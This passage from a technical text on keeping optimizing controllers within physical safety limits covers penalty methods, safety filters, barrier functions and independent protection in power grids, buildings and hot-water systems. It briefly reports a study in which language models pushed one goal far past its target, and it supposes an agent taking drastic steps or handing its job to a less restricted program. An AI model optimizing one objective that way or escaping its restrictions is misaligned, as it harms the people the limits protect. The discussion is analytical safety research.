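where J_R(π) is the expected total reward under policy π, J_C(π) is the expected total cost and d is the budget. Most algorithms turn this into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

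L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and updating the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

where η sets the size of each adjustment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price, which rises while the cost is over budget and can fall once the policy is safely within it.

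A learned penalty can rise when violations become more profitable. In the two-plant city, a $5 remote plant raised the saving from each megawatt of overload to $45, so the fixed $40 penalty no longer prevented overloads. Suppose the operator instead starts the penalty at $40, with η = 0.2 and a budget of 1 MW of average overload. The optimizer sends 150 MW over the 100 MW line, which exceeds the overload budget by 49 MW. The penalty then rises by 0.2 × 49, to $49.80. This is more than the $45 saving, so the flow returns to 100 MW without anyone recalculating the penalty.

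This protection lasts only while λ keeps updating. Once engineers freeze λ at the end of training, it has the same weakness as any fixed penalty.

### Limits that hold only on average

The city's learned penalty also has a serious flaw. While the line stays within its rating, the penalty falls by $0.20 at each update, because the overload is below the 1 MW budget. After 25 updates it drops below $45, and the optimizer sends 150 MW again. After that, the line is overloaded by 50 MW once every 50 updates. The average overload is exactly 1 MW, so the policy meets its budget even though it repeatedly sends 150 MW through a line that begins to fail at 125 MW.

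A budget of zero would stop the cycle because the penalty would never fall. It would not prevent the overload that causes the optimizer to raise the penalty. Overloads do no damage in a simulator, but a controller that learns on a real power line could destroy the line during training.

A limit on the average temperature also gives the spare room little protection. If the controller turns the heating off for three days out of five and heats the room fully on the other two, the temperature averages 12°C. This saves $6 a day, $2 more than half heating, but leaves the room at 8°C most of the time.

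Swings in the penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) are a known weakness of these algorithms. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain them using control theory. The standard update adds up past violations, which is integral control, so the weight rises only after violations have begun and stays high after they end. Stooke and colleagues damped the swings by adding one term that responds to the current violation and another that responds to how fast the constrained quantity is changing.

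The benchmark study *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) found a similar benefit from the added terms. It also found that, on a task with a speed limit, adding a learned multiplier to the PPO algorithm cut violations by 98% but also reduced reward by 45%. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) reports that results can also depend heavily on η.

More recent work has reduced the oscillation but not ended it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the disturbances that raise or lower the cost and compensates for them, though all its tests were in simulation.

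A single penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) is also a problem for local limits because it is the same in every situation. Some algorithms train a neural network to set a different weight for each situation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such a network can make the oscillation worse and can wrongly penalize safe situations that are close to dangerous ones. Its method adds immediate feedback to compensate for the multiplier's slow response.

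### A power grid with safety as a second objective

Zhang, Shen and colleagues applied a multi-objective approach to simulated power grids in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (March 2026). Their agent redirects power by switching lines and changing connections inside substations. They began with hard limits on line flow and voltage but found these unhelpful for learning, because an agent that learns only whether it broke a limit can't tell which way to improve.

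They therefore replaced the limits with a safety cost, a weighted sum of the share of lines over their ratings and the share of connection points with abnormal voltage. A network called the safety critic predicts this cost. Every 200 training steps, a language model reviews low-reward actions and proposes alternatives. The simulator tests these and adds the results to the agent's training data.

The table shows how often at least one line was overloaded or one voltage was out of range, and how many five-minute steps the grid survived. ACE is an earlier method in which a language model guides the agent without a safety critic.

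| Method | 36-bus grid: overload | Voltage | Steps survived | 118-bus grid: overload | Voltage | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL with physics-based rules | 0.45% | 3.99% | 514 | 0.94% | 4.98% | 69 |
| SAC | 2.49% | 7.07% | 518 | 1.03% | 4.34% | 92 |
| ACE | 1.38% | 2.46% | 619 | 0.85% | 6.79% | 190 |
| ACE with safety critic | 1.50% | 3.67% | 684 | 0.49% | 3.11% | 271 |
| Full method | 0.82% | 1.44% | 1,028 | 0.42% | 1.73% | 357 |

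The full method survived longest on both grids. (Its 1,028 steps on the smaller grid exceed the paper's stated test length of 864 steps.) The physics-based rules had the lowest overload rate on the smaller grid, but the grid lasted only about half as long. The overload rate covers only the period before collapse, so a low rate doesn't always mean a safer grid.

Adding the safety critic, which gives ACE its second objective, roughly halved both kinds of violation on the larger grid but made both more common on the smaller one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the critic penalized some actions too heavily there. The full method's further gains came from its safety-focused language model.

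The published design also gives the safety objective little direct influence. The policy is penalized only if the predicted safety cost exceeds 1, but the safety critic can only output values between 0 and 1, so the penalty as described never applies. The multiplier depends on the same excess, so it never changes, and changing it would not alter the policy's penalty weight. The safety critic can still affect the agent indirectly, because it shares part of its network with the critic that predicts reward.

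Even with a working penalty, the safety cost would protect any single line poorly. It counts a line at 143% of its rating the same as a line at 101%. On the smaller grid, which has 59 lines, one overloaded line raises the overload share by only 1.7 percentage points. An agent could lower its safety cost by relieving two slight overloads and creating one severe one.

### Updates that improve both objectives

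Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, instead measure risk separately from reward and look for policy changes that improve both.

The risk score runs from 0 to 1 and follows this rule:

risk now = s + γ(1 − s) × expected risk at the next step.

Here, s measures the current violation. It is 0 when every limit holds and approaches 1 as the violation becomes severe. The factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later violations less weight. With exact measurements, the score is zero only if the policy will never break a limit from that point on. So a car that is still clear of an obstacle but moving too fast to stop already has a positive score. Designers can also make s follow the worst violation closely, so that many safe lines don't mask one overloaded line.

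Suppose a policy has two settings, and each training update changes them a little. Performance improves fastest when only the first setting rises, while risk falls fastest when the first setting falls and the second rises by the same amount. These directions, written as the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 1), conflict.

A weighted average of the two directions improves both objectives only if the weight on performance is between 1/2 and 2/3. A lower weight makes performance worse, and a higher weight raises risk. The range changes during training and disappears if the directions are exactly opposite, so a fixed weight can stop improving both.

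Hao and colleagues instead remove from each direction the part that opposes the other. The performance direction becomes (0.5, 0.5) and the risk direction becomes (0, 1). The weighted combination of the two is about (0.29, 0.71), which improves performance and reduces risk. If the original directions are almost opposite, the method drops performance for that update and only reduces risk.

They prove that a small enough combined update raises performance and lowers risk whenever the directions conflict. They assume the algorithm has the exact directions, but in practice it estimates them from a sample of experience. Even when the update lowers risk, the policy may still exceed the limits.

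Their braking test used 15 combinations of a car's speed and distance from an obstacle. After 1,600 updates, the new policy stopped in time in every case, and its cost averaged 1.05% above the best possible. CPO, an older algorithm that keeps each update within a cost budget, also stopped every time, but its cost was 39.44% above the best. PPO with a learned multiplier failed to stop in at least one case.

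They also tested simulated robots on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. The table gives violation rates and rewards near the end of training.

| Task | New method: violations | Reward | PPO with multiplier: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 4.91% | 23.7 | 46.50% | 19.3 |
| CarGoal | 0.48% | 28.6 | 48.47% | 25.8 |
| DoggoGoal | 0.30% | 25.1 | 3.29% | 21.9 |
| RacecarGoal | 4.49% | 13.9 | 17.63% | 3.3 |

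Part of this gap reflects different aims, because a learned multiplier is meant to keep average cost within a budget, while the new method is meant to push risk toward zero. The new method's safety also came with lower reward on the racecar task, where a rival method called FRI earned 25.9, nearly twice as much, but had a violation rate of 84%.

These are the most encouraging results for multi-objective learning here, because a gain in performance does not directly offset an increase in risk when the two conflict. But a violation rate near 5% is far too high for a limit that protects a transformer or a patient. Hao and colleagues also didn't vary the strength of the optimizer, so we can't tell from their tests whether the protection would hold as agents improve.

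### Is alignment a multi-objective problem?

Some researchers argue that AI systems in general should have several objectives. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) observe in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* that ethical, legal and safety frameworks all require a decision-maker to consider several factors that may conflict.

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximizing a single reward is enough to produce intelligence. They argued that one number can represent weighted combinations of goals and even an aversion to risk. In a 2021 paper, Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted combinations miss some good policies, and that an agent with only a total score can't easily adapt when priorities change. An agent that keeps a separate score for each goal can learn policies for several sets of priorities in advance.

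Protecting a physical limit doesn't always require a vector of scores. The square-root total and the penalty for temperatures below 12°C are both single numbers, and half heating scores best under both. But keeping the scores separate makes it easier to see which room is worse off because of a saving and to change the rule later.

Training a language model toward one goal can make it much worse at another. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the balance between helpfulness and safety as intrinsically multi-objective. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), training Mistral-7B only to be helpful cut its share of harmless answers from 69% to 39%. Training it only to be safe raised that share to 99% but lowered its helpfulness score from 2.3 to −7.2. Safe RLHF, which uses a learned multiplier, raised helpfulness to 5.0 and left the harmless share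 almost unchanged at 68%.

### Can language models balance two bounded goals?

Separate scores help only if an agent acts on all of them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this in *BioBlue* with two small and now well outdated language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In one task, the model had to keep two quantities within 10 units of a target of 100 while both drifted at random. At each of 100 steps, it chose how much to add to each quantity, then saw a separate reward for each. Each unit added earned one point, but when a quantity was outside its range, its reward fell by ten points for every unit between it and the target.

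Both models largely succeeded when they had only one quantity to control, but with two they often did well at first and then pushed one far beyond its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept the first quantity close to 100 but added more and more to the second. At step 99 it added 325 units, which left the second quantity 10,984 units too high. It earned 325 points for the addition and lost 109,840 for the excess.

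In another task, the models divided up to ten units at each step between two totals, with diminishing rewards and a penalty for imbalance. At the end of one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku was giving everything to the same total, earning less than one point per step and losing 460. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, the team's forum account by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that an explicit reminder to balance the goals helped considerably but that some failures remained.

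An agent that simply added up its rewards would have stopped much earlier, so these failures differ from those of a controller that overloads a line because the penalty is too low. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that earlier training with weighted sums may have taught the models to favor one goal. They also suggest that models copy their own recent actions, which fits the steady increases in GPT-4o mini's choices at least as well. With ten trials per model and no overall failure rates, the study can't establish the cause or show how current models would perform.

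Most replies to the forum account were about terminology, and the team renamed this behavior from "utility monster" to "runaway optimiser" after a reader objected. A more substantial objection is that bounded goals may not limit an agent's methods. An agent that must hold a room at 20°C could take drastic steps to become slightly more certain of success, or give the job to a more powerful program with fewer restrictions. Additional objectives would discourage this only if they covered the side effects.

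## Can a limit be enforced outside the optimizer?

A mechanism outside the optimizer can enforce a limit because it doesn't trade violations for savings elsewhere. In the two-plant city, a safety filter would keep the flow within the line's 100 MW rating and make the local plant supply the rest, even after the optimizer gained the $5 remote plant. But the filter is only as reliable as its model, sensors and list of limits.

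Engineers use three main kinds of enforcement, often together:

- A safety filter checks each proposed action and corrects it if necessary.
- Predictive control plans ahead within tightened limits and always keeps a safe fallback.
- Independent protection equipment has its own sensors and shuts something off when a reading passes a set value.

### Slowing down near the limit

A filter has to act before the system reaches the limit. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that a system can satisfy every limit now and still have no way to avoid a violation later.

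One solution is a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive inside the limit and zero at the limit. For a room that must stay at or below 27°C, h can be 27 − T, where T is the temperature. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h.

For the room, this becomes

rise in temperature per hour ≤ α × (27 − T).

The rate constant α sets how quickly the room's temperature may close the remaining gap to the limit. Suppose α is 0.5 per hour, the room warms by 2°C an hour without cooling, and each kilowatt of cooling slows the rise by 0.5°C an hour.

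| Room temperature | Fastest permitted rise (°C per hour) | Least cooling the filter allows (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| 24°C | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 26°C | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 26.8°C | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| 27°C | 0 | 4.0 |

The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the one the optimizer proposed. If the optimizer proposes 2 kW of cooling, the filter makes no change while the room is at or below 25°C. At 26°C it raises the cooling to 3 kW.

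Digital controllers use a step-by-step version, which *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) states as a minimum ratio of each value of h to the previous one. With a check every six minutes, the distance to 27°C must be at least 95% of what it was at the previous check. Multiplying a positive distance by 0.95 never makes it zero, so the room never passes 27°C if the model is right and the cooling is powerful enough.

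There is some evidence that correcting a controller's actions works better than penalizing them. In *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a cooling controller that first learned from examples and then had its actions corrected broke temperature limits far less than one with penalties in its reward, and it still saved substantial power.

### Keeping a safe way back

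The barrier condition restricts only the present rate of change, so it can fail to prevent a problem that builds up over hours. Suppose the room's cooling unit can deliver only 3.5 kW and the heat in the example lasts for six hours. Even with the unit at full power, the room will warm by 0.25°C an hour, or 1.5°C in total. To stay within its limit, the room has to start at 25.5°C or below, but the barrier condition would allow it to start at 26.4°C.

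A predictive safety filter avoids this by planning several steps ahead. It looks for a plan that starts with an action as close as possible to the proposed one, stays within every limit, and ends in a state that a simple controller can hold indefinitely. If it later finds no new plan, the controller can carry out the rest of the previous plan. With a good forecast, this filter would cool the room to 25.5°C before the heat arrived.

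Forecasts are imperfect, so engineers tighten the limits inside the plan. If the prediction can be wrong by 0.1°C for each hour ahead, the plan must keep the room at or below 26.9°C after one hour and 26.4°C after six. The room would then have to start at 24.9°C. The safety certificate that Ziadi and colleagues calculated for eight houses similarly tightens the comfort limits by about 1°C. A third of that tightening comes from how strongly the controller reacts to changes in its readings, so a controller that reacts more strongly needs tighter limits.

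Planning at every step takes a lot of computation. A method that uses less simulates one fixed emergency maneuver, such as braking, and allows the proposed action only if the maneuver would still work one step later. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that this method can be too cautious. If a car is about to steer around an obstacle and its emergency maneuver is to brake in a straight line, the filter may force it to brake even though steering would have been safe. A newer method called gatekeeper also checks later times for starting the maneuver, so it can let the car steer past the obstacle first.

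### Protection with its own sensors

Independent protection is simpler because it doesn't need to predict what the optimizer will do. A boiler can have a cut-out that stops the burner when a separate thermometer reads too high, and a power line can have a relay that disconnects it when the current is too high.

This protection is valuable because it is independent. If the optimizer and the safety filter both read a thermometer stuck at 24°C, they will make the same mistake, but a cut-out with its own thermometer can still act. *Physical AI* (2026) gives three conditions for a separate checker to work: its limits must be correct, it must operate fast enough, and its failures must be sufficiently independent of the system it checks.

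Suppose the filter and the cut-out each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, they will fail together once in 10,000 times. But if a tenth of the filter's failures come from a shared power supply that also disables the cut-out, they will fail together about once in 1,000 times. Both also need to be out of reach of any optimizer that can edit software.

Shutting something off can also cause harm in a coupled system. In the city, a relay that disconnects the line at 120 MW would protect the line but suddenly cut off most of the city's power. The Iberian blackout spread in a similar way, as plants that disconnected to protect themselves raised the voltage at others. A cut-out is therefore better as a last resort, set above the filter's limit but below the point of damage.

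### A shield for a simulated power grid

In April 2026, Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a filter of this general kind, called a shield. A learned high-level policy proposes either disconnecting one power line or doing nothing. The shield simulates the grid one step ahead and vetoes the action if any line would exceed 98% of its rating. After a veto, the controller does nothing. (The main text also describes a search for the closest safe action, but the implementation notes give doing nothing as the replacement.)

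Malik trained the policy on a small grid, without safety limits in its reward, and compared it with a simpler "flat" policy that chooses grid actions directly. One stress test forced a line out of service on the small grid. Another used a larger, 59-line grid that was not used in training. An episode ended when the grid collapsed or after 200 steps.

| Controller | Small grid after an outage: steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes per episode | Large unseen grid: peak line loading | Vetoes per episode |
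|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat policy | 50 | 121% | 0 | 88% | 0 |
| Shield without high-level policy | 158 | 114% | 23.6 | 91% | 18.8 |
| High-level policy without shield | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 98% | 0 |
| High-level policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 | 87% | 12.4 |

On the small grid, adding the shield tripled the flat policy's survival time, but the average peak loading was still 114%, well above the limit the shield was supposed to enforce. This is likely because doing nothing can't relieve a line that the outage has already overloaded. Malik also notes that looking one step ahead may miss overloads that spread later.

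The full system did much better, but the shield may have contributed little. It vetoed only about one action in 800, and Malik did not report how the high-level policy performed without it in this test. Under normal conditions, random actions with a shield survived only 102 steps, compared with 164 for the flat policy without one, which also suggests that a good policy may have mattered more than the shield.

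The large grid gives weak evidence that a shield helps on unfamiliar grids. All four controllers survived the full 200 steps, and the flat policy's peak loading was almost the same as the full system's. The shield most clearly helped the high-level policy, lowering its peak loading from 98% to 87%. On another unseen grid, the full system survived an average of 190 steps with a peak loading of 84%, but Malik reported no results for other controllers.

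### A floor on the thermostat in a real house

In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested a predictive controller and a reinforcement learning controller for about a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. Separate software prevented both from setting the thermostat below 17°C. The occupants preferred 18°C at night and 20°C during the day, with an average of 19.5°C.

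| | Ordinary thermostat | Predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9°C | 19.1°C | 18.3°C |
| Energy saved, adjusted for the weather | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, also adjusted for indoor temperature | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |

The learned controller's saving fell by more than half after the adjustment for indoor temperature, so much of it came from keeping the house colder. The occupants reported discomfort three times. The floor allowed this because it was a safety limit, well below the temperature they wanted. (The differences between the two controllers' savings were not statistically significant.)

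The floor also applied only to the thermostat setting, so it would not have kept the house above 17°C if the heating had broken down. The controller and the thermostat used sensors in different places, so the thermostat often stopped the heating earlier than the controller had planned. Communication and measurement failures interrupted the learned controller five times, for about seven days in total. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat to confirm that each command took effect.

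*A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) applies a predictive safety filter to heavy machinery. An RL agent controls the loader's speed while the filter keeps both the front and rear of the machine within limits. The researchers tested the system on a real loader in construction-site conditions, with a conservative margin for errors in the filter's model.

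### Where enforcement fails

A filter can approve an unsafe action if the filter's model is wrong. A stronger optimizer makes this more likely because it compares more actions. Suppose one in 10,000 possible actions is unsafe but passes the filter. An optimizer that compares ten random actions will encounter such an action in about 0.1% of its decisions. One that compares 100,000, as Luo and colleagues' cooling system did every five minutes, will encounter about ten in every decision. It may well choose one, since running equipment too hot often saves energy.

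Errors in a model are hard to find when the same model is used to train and test a controller. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained cooling controllers in a digital twin, a detailed simulation calibrated to a real data center. Letting the controller adjust the chilled water as well as the air handlers raised the energy saving from 3.1% to 4.1%, and the air entering the servers stayed between 18 and 27°C. The stronger optimizer therefore saved more without crossing its limits. However, the researchers also used the twin to screen the controllers and measure the results, so an error in the twin could have gone undetected throughout.

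Delay is another weakness. If the room's thermometer lags by 15 minutes and visitors warm the room by 2°C an hour, the temperature rises 0.5°C before the filter responds. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) handles a known delay between a command and its effect by applying the barrier condition to a predicted state, with an extra allowance for prediction error. Smoothing noisy readings also adds delay. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) shows that a controller that relies on smoothed signals can guarantee only that any violation of the limit stays within a known bound.

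Sometimes no safe action exists. Suppose two rooms share a cooling unit that delivers 6 kW, and each needs 4 kW to stay at 27°C. Separate filters would each find a safe action for their own room, but the unit can't carry out both. One filter needs to check both rooms together, early enough for the unit to cool them in advance.

Designers also have to decide what happens when every option breaks a limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that the commercial cooling system Luo and colleagues tested returns control to the existing controller when it finds no safe action. This helps only if the existing controller can do better. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead trained a filter to choose the action with the least predicted harm. After a strong push, their simulated humanoid robot gave up its balance and fell away from a nearby person. They also demonstrated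 the controller on a real robot but note that the filter's learned estimate of safety is not a formal guarantee.

A filter also can't enforce a limit that nobody listed. Malik's shield is designed to prevent overloaded lines and disconnected sections of the grid, so it might miss a voltage problem like the one in Spain. Enforcing one limit can even push the system closer to another. If the city had a second line with no listed limit, a filter on the first would lead the optimizer to send more of the cheap power over the second.

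### Why the back-off belongs in the enforced limit

The barrier condition slows the room's approach to the 27°C limit but still lets it get very close. If warmer air always saves energy, the optimizer will let the room warm as fast as the filter allows. Starting from 24°C, the room would reach about 26.8°C after five hours and 26.98°C after ten. A small thermometer error could then put the room over the limit.

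A penalty for temperatures close to the limit would be an unreliable back-off, because a large enough saving could outweigh it. The designers have to lower the limit in the filter itself:

enforced limit = true limit − sensor error − (fastest rise × delay).

If the thermometer can read 0.3°C too low, and the room can warm by 2°C an hour during a 15-minute delay, the enforced limit is 27 − 0.3 − (2 × 0.25) = 26.2°C. The optimizer may still keep the room at a reading of exactly 26.2°C. In the worst case, the room is really at 26.5°C when the visitors arrive and reaches 27°C before the filter responds. The cooling must then be powerful enough to stop the rise at once. If the filter's model could also be wrong, the limit would have to be lower still.

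If each degree of cooling costs $0.40 an hour, as in the earlier office example, this back-off costs $0.32 an hour. The back-off doesn't account for a broken cooling unit or a heat source stronger than the designers expected.

### What a filter costs

In theory, a perfect filter doesn't reduce performance in the long run. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers a filter that blocks an action only if it would take the system out of the largest region in which it can stay safe forever. The paper proves that an agent that learns to act optimally with this filter performs as well as the best policy that never breaks the limit. The safety guarantee holds for any learning algorithm, so a stronger agent can't defeat a perfect filter.

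The limit itself can still be expensive. In the city with the $5 plant, supplying power while keeping the line within its rating costs $3,000 an hour, compared with $750 if the line could carry all 150 MW. The theorem implies only that a perfect filter would add nothing to the $3,000.

Real filters are imperfect because the largest safe region is hard to calculate. Oh and colleagues note that the standard exact method becomes impractical beyond about six continuous variables, far too few for a power grid. They tested two approximate filters on a simulated car. One used a neural network to judge whether each action was safe and allowed some violations, though fewer than the methods without a filter. The other simulated whether the car could still stop safely and had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. With either filter, the car performed at least as well by the end of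 training as it did without one.

A car can stop as a fallback, but a power grid has no equivalent because its generators must keep meeting demand. The performance lost to filtering also depends on the task. In a walking task, the humanoid robot kept 97% of its unfiltered score, with a safety rate of 99.95%.

A filter can reduce performance more if engineers add it after training. The agent may repeatedly propose actions that the filter blocks, which makes the system switch back and forth near the limit. In a heat pump, this could cause frequent starts and stops that waste energy and increase wear. Training with the filter in place lets the agent adapt to the corrections.

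In a coupled system, enforcing a limit in one part of the network may create problems in others. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) reports that grid operators in several countries are considering such safeguards for small generators and other local equipment. It also says that researchers know little about how filters would affect services such as keeping the grid's frequency stable. For example, a filter that protects a local line might stop a battery from supplying power when the wider grid needs it.

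A filter can also hide a dangerous controller. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026), which studies building controls, recommends measuring violations before and after the filter's corrections, then testing again with the final safeguard switched off. In a simulator, this would show engineers how much damage the optimizer might do if the filter failed.

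## When should a local limit be absolute, and when can it carry a price?

A safety filter can enforce any limit its designers give it, so they have to decide which limits it should enforce. Economists have long studied a similar choice in regulation, where a government that wants less pollution can cap a factory's emissions or tax every tonne. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) examines which works better when the government is unsure what cleaning up will cost.

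### Weitzman's comparison

With perfect information, both methods give the same result, because the government can choose the tax that leads the factory to emit exactly the capped amount. Under uncertainty, a cap fixes emissions and lets the cost vary, while a tax lets emissions vary. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is

Δ ≈ σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″).

Here σ² is the variance of the cost of cleaning up one more unit, and C″ is how fast that cost rises. B″ is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes, and it is negative because each further unit is worth less.

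For a power line, "cleaning up" means keeping the flow down. The cost is the savings the optimizer gives up, and the benefit is the damage it avoids. Let g be how much the saving from one more megawatt falls with each megawatt of overload, and h how much the damage from one more megawatt rises. The formula becomes

advantage of a price ≈ σ²(g − h) / (2g²).

Suppose g is $2.

| How damage rises | Savings uncertain by σ = $10 | Savings uncertain by σ = $20 |
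|---|---|---|
| Slowly (h = $1) | Price better by $12.50 an hour | Price better by $50 an hour |
| Steeply (h = $10) | Fixed limit better by $100 an hour | Fixed limit better by $400 an hour |

If the designers misjudge the savings by $10 per megawatt, a price will make the flow 5 MW higher or lower than they expected. That flexibility is useful when damage rises slowly, because the optimizer is responding to real savings, but when damage rises steeply, an extra 5 MW costs far more than it saves.

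In the two-plant city, every extra megawatt saves the same amount, so g is zero and the formula has no finite value. Weitzman treats this as the worst case for a price, because a tiny misjudgment leads to far more or far less than the desired quantity. The city's $40 penalty failed this way once the optimizer gained a cheaper plant. Linear programs typically have straight-line costs, so the problem is common in dispatch.

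A fixed quantity has a further advantage over a price when restraint is most expensive at times when it is also most valuable. During a heat wave, for example, limiting the flow on a power line becomes both more expensive and more valuable, because demand for cheap imports rises while the amount the line can safely carry falls.

### What a stronger optimizer changes

A designer who sets a penalty today must guess what savings a later optimizer will find. In the city, an extra megawatt over the line saved from $5 to $45, depending on which new equipment the optimizer controlled. Where damage rises steeply, an upgrade that doubles the uncertainty about these savings makes a fixed limit four times as valuable.

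A stronger optimizer is a reason for an absolute limit only where damage rises steeply. Where damage rises slowly, a price becomes four times as valuable, so a stronger optimizer is a reason to keep the price and check it more often.

The analogy with regulation is imperfect. Weitzman assumes small uncertainties and smooth curves, so the formula can't quantify a sudden failure or a large jump in capability. The model also fixes a quantity that the factory must produce exactly, whereas a line's rating is only a maximum. The optimizer can stay below the rating when savings are small, so a limit is less wasteful than the formula implies.

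Grid operators also know more than a government does, because they can often see the optimizer's estimated savings before it acts. They can act faster too, since they rerun the dispatch every few minutes. Weitzman notes that the choice between setting prices and setting quantities stops mattering if planners can adjust continually and producers respond at once.

Software can also follow more complicated instructions. Weitzman compared one price with one quantity because detailed schedules take a lot of work to write and are hard for people to understand. Later economists objected that a sufficiently detailed price schedule can work better than a fixed quantity. In principle, designers could charge an optimizer for the exact damage at every level of overload.

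To set the right price, a regulator would have to know the damage curve. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang, 2026) considers a regulator who can use any payment schedule but knows only the average benefit of cutting pollution, not whether the benefit is high or low when cutting is expensive. The policy with the best worst-case result for this regulator is a fixed minimum cut.

Suppose a price leads the optimizer to leave 20 MW of margin on the power line when imports save little and none when they save a lot. In the worst case, danger arises only on the days with no margin, so the 20 MW costs money without protecting anything. A margin of 10 MW every day avoids this failure because it is also there on the dangerous days.

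Kang also shows that a uniform price becomes best if the regulator knows that cuts tend to be cheapest when they are most valuable. He stresses that the main result applies only when information is scarce and the aim is a worst-case guarantee. Those conditions fairly describe protecting a grid from collapse, but designing for the worst case would be far too cautious for office temperatures.

### Which limits should be absolute?

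The strongest reason to make a limit absolute is that damage rises sharply past a threshold, so even a small error beyond it does great harm. Coupling often creates such thresholds. In Weitzman's example, a large manufacturer makes too few ball bearings, which leaves machines and materials idle all along the production line. The loss is far greater than the value of the missing bearings.

Irreversible damage is another reason to make a limit absolute. An operator who sets the penalty for a warm office too low will hear complaints and can raise it, but if the operator discovers the same mistake because a transformer was destroyed, raising the penalty won't restore it.

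People also need time to correct a price before it leads to serious harm. Even a slow hazard can therefore justify an absolute limit if it is so hard to see that the damage could develop before anyone notices.

It also matters who is harmed and whether they chose the trade-off. A household can accept a cooler bedroom in return for a lower bill, but a tenant who falls ill because the landlord saved on heating made no such choice. A penalty in the optimizer's objective is not money paid to the tenant.

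Before engineers connect new equipment to the optimizer, they should make a limit absolute if exceeding it would cause a sharp jump in harm or irreversible damage. Nobody will have tested whether the old price is still high enough to outweigh the savings the new equipment makes possible.

These criteria lead to different rules for four limits:

| Limit | How damage grows | Time to correct a mistake | Who is harmed | Suitable rule |
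|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line heating | Gradually, then failure | Minutes | The owner, then everyone the line serves | Price up to the emergency rating, absolute above it |
| Voltage at which generators disconnect | Suddenly | Seconds | Everyone on the grid | Absolute, with a back-off |
| Office comfort | Gradually | Hours | The occupants | Price, with an absolute limit for health |
| Hot-water temperature | Bacteria multiply unseen | Days to weeks | Anyone who breathes in the spray | Absolute, and stricter for vulnerable people |

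Line heating needs both a price and an absolute limit. Suppose the city's line has an emergency rating of 115 MW for one hour. The operator could charge for flow between 100 and 115 MW and forbid anything higher. When the $5 plant made overloads profitable, the optimizer would have stopped at 115 MW instead of 150, leaving 10 MW before the line begins to fail. ERCOT's capped penalties put a price on overloads but don't forbid them, so enforcing an absolute limit depends on operators and protection equipment.

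Generator voltage is the clearest case for an absolute limit, because each plant that disconnected in Spain raised the voltage at other plants within seconds. The limit has to be below the lowest voltage at which any nearby plant is set to disconnect. ENTSO-E also wants market mechanisms to stay aligned with the system's physical limits, which an energy price alone does not ensure.

### Keeping hot water safe

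*Legionella* bacteria can cause a severe pneumonia called Legionnaires' disease in people who inhale contaminated droplets, for example in a shower. According to *Compromised Effectiveness of Thermal Inactivation of Legionella pneumophila in Water Heater Sediments*, the main disease-causing species grows best between 25 and 45°C, and the number of bacteria that can be grown in a laboratory falls at 50°C and above. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Hot and cold water systems*, tells building operators to store hot water at 60°C or more and ensure that it reaches 50°C at the tap within a minute, or 55°C in healthcare premises.

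An energy optimizer tends to lower water temperatures toward these limits because hotter pipes lose more heat and heat pumps become less efficient as the water gets hotter. A shower needs water at only about 40°C.

Some *Legionella* bacteria can survive above 60°C, so that temperature is not a sharp safety threshold. In one experiment, 10% to 25% of the cells in half of the strains tested survived 30 minutes at 70°C. The more important threshold is around 50°C, below which the bacteria can multiply. An hour at 45°C probably does little harm, but several weeks could do a great deal. *Foresight 2035*, an expert review of *Legionella* research, warns that concentrations can rise as much as a hundredfold in a few weeks and that monthly sampling can easily miss this.

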